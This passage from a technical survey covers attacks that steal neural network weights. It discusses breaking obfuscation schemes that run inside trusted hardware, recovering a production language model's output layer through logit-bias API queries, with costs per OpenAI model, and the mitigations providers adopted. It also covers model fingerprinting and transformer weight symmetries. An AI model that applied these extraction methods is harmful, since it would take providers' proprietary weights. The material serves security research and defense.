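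Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often under these schemes can make the weights easier to recover, contrary to the usual advice. Keeping the secrets fixed would not make ArrowCloak safe either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

### Mixing the columns with one another

In all the schemes that Collapse breaks, each disguised column contains just one private column, apart from the mask. *GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead divides a layer's columns into groups and replaces each column with a secret combination of all the columns in its group. A disguised column then generally has no single counterpart in the public checkpoint.

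The TEE has to undo this mixing with one matrix multiplication per group. With k groups, this takes about n²l/k multiplications. If a layer with 768 columns has four groups, the TEE does a quarter of the work meant for the GPU. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their ArrowMatch experiments for this reason. Zhang and colleagues, however, measured an overhead of only 19% compared with an unprotected model, and report nearly as much protection as keeping all the weights secret. Wang and colleagues based their objection on the number of operations rather than on timings, so the two assessments don't directly contradict each other. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes a more general trade-off between security and speed, because the secure schemes use the TEE so often that they are slower than the insecure ones.

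GroupCover may also reveal which columns it has mixed. It groups columns by the distances between them, and Zhou and colleagues point out that fine-tuning barely changes these distances. An attacker could therefore use the public checkpoint to guess the groups, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

Their own proposal mixes columns in random pairs, which takes much less computation to undo. With the example network's columns, (1, 2) and (3, −1), the GPU might receive their sum, (4, 1), and twice the first plus three times the second, (11, 1). On the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 9 and 23. The TEE recovers the first output as 3·9 − 23 = 4 and the second as 23 − 2·9 = 5. Recovering each output takes only a few operations, however wide the layer is.

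The complete scheme also mixes the rows of the weight matrix and adds both kinds of mask. The GPU receives

X′ = XA and W′ = A⁻¹(W + S + L)B,

where A and B are secret mixing matrices with few non-zero entries. In the product X′W′, A and A⁻¹ cancel, and the TEE then undoes B and subtracts the effects of the masks. Running one attention block and one feed-forward block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

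Against this scheme, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about what an attacker could achieve without the weights. The results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times that baseline. The highest was for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million parameters, on SST-2, where the stolen model reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% without the weights.

Zhou and colleagues say that they didn't adapt Collapse to the new scheme for this test, and they don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak's original tests had the same limitation. If the scheme mixed only columns, a tailored attack would have an obvious starting point. Apart from the masks, each disguised column would lie in the plane of two private columns, and a layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs to check against the public checkpoint. Mixing the rows as well prevents this comparison, but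 the experiments don't show how hard the mixing would be to undo.

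## The output layer of a production language model

In most of the networks described so far, a recovered layer is ambiguous only in the order and scale of its neurons. The last layer of a language model is more ambiguous because no activation function separates it from its inputs. In early 2024, two research groups independently showed how much of this layer users could recover from OpenAI's models through a public API.

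### Many scores from a short list of numbers

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the model computes a hidden vector h with d entries and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token. The result, s = Wh, gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

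Suppose a model has three tokens and d = 2. The rows of W are (1, 2) for "cat", (3, −1) for "dog" and (4, 1) for "fish". For h = (2, 1), the scores are 4, 5 and 9. Other matrices give the same scores if the hidden vector changes to match, because

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

for every invertible d-by-d matrix G.

| What G does to the columns of W | Rows of WG | G⁻¹h | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2), (3, −1), (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 4, 5, 9 |
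| Swaps them | (2, 1), (−1, 3), (1, 4) | (1, 2) | 4, 5, 9 |
| Doubles the first | (2, 2), (6, −1), (8, 1) | (1, 1) | 4, 5, 9 |
| Adds the first to the second | (1, 3), (3, 2), (4, 5) | (1, 1) | 4, 5, 9 |

The second and third rows show permutation and scaling. The last row mixes the columns, which would be impossible directly after a ReLU. The output layer has no activation function between W and h, so the outputs alone do not rule out this version.

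The score for "fish" is always the sum of the other two, whichever G the attacker chooses, so the three scores vary in only two independent directions. Real models have tens of thousands of tokens or more in their vocabulary but only a few thousand hidden values. An attacker who collects more than d score vectors can therefore find d by counting their independent directions.

Any d independent score vectors, written side by side, already form a matrix WG, where the columns of G are the unknown hidden vectors. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collect more than d vectors and use a singular value decomposition, which is less sensitive to rounding.

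The ambiguity, G, is large but much smaller than W. OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536 hidden values and a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens, so W has about 156 million entries and G has about 2.4 million, or 1.5% as many.

### Reading the scores through an API

Commercial APIs did not return the scores themselves. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues add a large bias B to four tokens, which brings them into the top five alongside the token R that the model would otherwise rank first. If y stands for a returned log probability, then

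yᵢ − B − y_R = sᵢ − s_R,

because softmax subtracts the same constant from every score. Each query therefore reveals four score differences, and about 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The common constant remains unknown, as it did for classifiers that return probabilities, so W is also ambiguous by one row added to all its rows.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes but asked them not to publish two. Carlini and colleagues recovered W only for the two oldest models and estimated the cost of recovering it for the others.

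| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | – |

To measure the error, they used least squares to find the d-by-d matrix that brings the recovered weights closest to the true ones, then took the root mean square of the remaining differences. The least-squares fit replaces the neuron matching used for ReLU networks.

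On six open models with hidden sizes from 768 to 8,192, the error was between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for randomly initialised weights. The flexibility of the fit can't explain this difference. Even for LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, fitting an unrelated random matrix would remove only about a quarter of the squared error.

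The attack found the hidden size with an error of at most one for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because about a dozen directions were so weak that they disappeared in low-precision arithmetic.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same observation to estimate the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo. The model's outputs appeared to span between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had added the extra directions.

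### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a bias with log probabilities. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported log probabilities.

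This increases the number of queries the attack needs but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead, and the bias needed equals the difference between the two scores. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the method above. As of December 2026, OpenAI still offers biases from −100 to 100 on some models.

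Chen and Gong (October 2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that chosen tokens can reveal the constant common to all the scores, which probabilities hide. Computers store large numbers less finely than small ones, so the rounding of a score plus a bias depends on the score's actual size. They recovered the 512-by-64 output matrix of a small model up to an invertible matrix G, with an error of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on tokens not used to fit G. Subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak in their tests.

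### When normalisation leaves only a rotation

Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector just before the output layer. RMSNorm, a common method, rescales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which can be treated as part of W.

The fixed length rules out most choices of G. In the example, the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have length √5. The version that mixes the columns turns them into (1, 1) and (−1, 2), with lengths √2 and √5, so it can't be the output of RMSNorm. Doubling a column also makes the lengths unequal, but swapping the columns preserves both. The remaining choices are the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They include reorderings and sign flips but not stretching or shrinking individual coordinates.

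Carlini and colleagues prove that queries can't narrow G any further, because the other layers can compensate for any rotation. With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry, the rotation must preserve or reverse the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

Using this is much harder than finding some WG. The normalised hidden vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid that the attacker has to find. This takes about d²/2 score vectors instead of d, and the computing time grows as d⁶. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters.

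Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated that the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. They roughly extrapolated that the calculation for the largest model would take thousands of years.

### Why the layer does not fit another model

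An attacker who has recovered WG can't attach it to other layers without knowing G. If the attacker connects the mixed version from the table to the original model's earlier layers, the scores for h = (2, 1) are 5, 8 and 13 instead of 4, 5 and 9. For h = (−1, 2), the highest-scoring token changes from "cat" to "fish". Reordering and rescaling the hidden values can't correct these errors.

The missing coordinates would have to come from the preceding layers. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers because they are non-linear. The attacker could instead look for a matrix G that makes every weight a value the model's number format can store. Providers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits, so very few matrices would qualify, but the search is NP-hard in general.

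A public checkpoint might make G easier to find. If fine-tuning had changed W only slightly, an attacker could fit G by comparing the recovered matrix with the public one, as Carlini and colleagues did with the true matrix. They did not test this, and the attacker would miss any fine-tuning changes that have the same effect as changing G.

The attacker can still use the recovered layer without knowing G. For any new output, they can calculate G⁻¹h, which contains the same information as h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses such transformed hidden vectors to help reconstruct a provider's secret prompts.

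### Recognising a model without knowing G

The set of possible score vectors is the same for W and WG, so it can identify a model whatever G is. In the example, any output in which the score for "fish" is not the sum of the other two must come from a different model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia-70M, which has public copies from many stages of training. An output from one copy was in that copy's set but not in the sets of the copies before and after it. Users can also monitor a provider this way. If the outputs change but the set does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or trained only parts of the model other than the output layer.

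Knowing the set also reduces the number of API calls needed for each further complete output, since d scores determine all the others. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate a reduction from 25,000 calls to about 800.

Anyone who has recovered WG can invent scores that pass this test. The ellipsoid gives a stricter test, and scores that pass it are hard to forge because the ellipsoid is so hard to recover. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that providers share the ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether a model produced a given output. The ellipsoid test requires log probabilities, which few providers still return.

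In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) use only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. They collected 100 complete rankings from Pythia-70M, then trained it for a single step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. They also prove that constructing a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard.

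An attacker with complete token rankings can also recover W approximately, up to a d-by-d matrix, by treating the ranks as scores. This weakens one of the defences Carlini and colleagues proposed, letting users ban tokens but not bias them, because a user who repeatedly bans the top token obtains the ranking one token at a time. For Pythia-70M, the first several hundred to several thousand tokens of the ranking were enough to identify the model but not to recover W with useful accuracy.

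### The rest of the transformer

Other parts of a transformer also contain pairs of matrices with no activation function between them. Each attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k by taking their dot product. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes the resulting symmetry, in which replacing q with Aq and k with (A⁻¹)ᵀk, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the dot product unchanged.

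| Part | Changes that leave the function the same |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys of one head | Any invertible matrix |
| The same, with rotary position encoding | Rotations within pairs of entries, and scaling |
| Values and output weights of one head | Any invertible matrix |
| Set of heads | Reordering |
| Feed-forward block with GELU | Reordering of neurons |
| Feed-forward block with SwiGLU | Reordering, and scaling of the branch without the activation |
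| Hidden values passed between blocks, with RMSNorm | One rotation for the whole model |

Zhao and colleagues describe the symmetries of the values and heads. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of entries in q and k by angles that depend on a token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only symmetries left are then rotations within the same pairs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that each head can still be rescaled, and gives the rule for SwiGLU, a feed-forward block that multiplies two branches.

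The rotation in the last row affects every block, because each block adds its output to the same list of hidden values. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), the matrices that read from and write to this list need matching changes, as do the token embeddings at the input and W at the output. Someone who combined blocks from two differently rotated copies would therefore have to convert the hidden values wherever a block from one copy follows a block from the other.

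This problem disappears if the attacker can query a block directly. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) chose the inputs to a feed-forward block in a small image classifier and read the block's numerical outputs. GELU has no kinks, so they measured its curvature instead, which reveals the neurons' weight directions up to order and sign. With 8,193 queries, the average cosine between recovered and true directions was about 0.92.

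The sign is ambiguous for the same reason as with ReLU, since GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z and the extra linear term has no curvature. Hasan and Vassilev kept the recovered directions, fitted the block's other parameters to further queries, and put the rebuilt block back into the classifier. The modified classifier predicted the same class as the original on more than 92% of images. The rebuilt block fits because the attacker already knows the coordinates of the block's inputs and outputs, so only the neurons inside it are ambiguous. A public language model API doesn't give this access to individual blocks.
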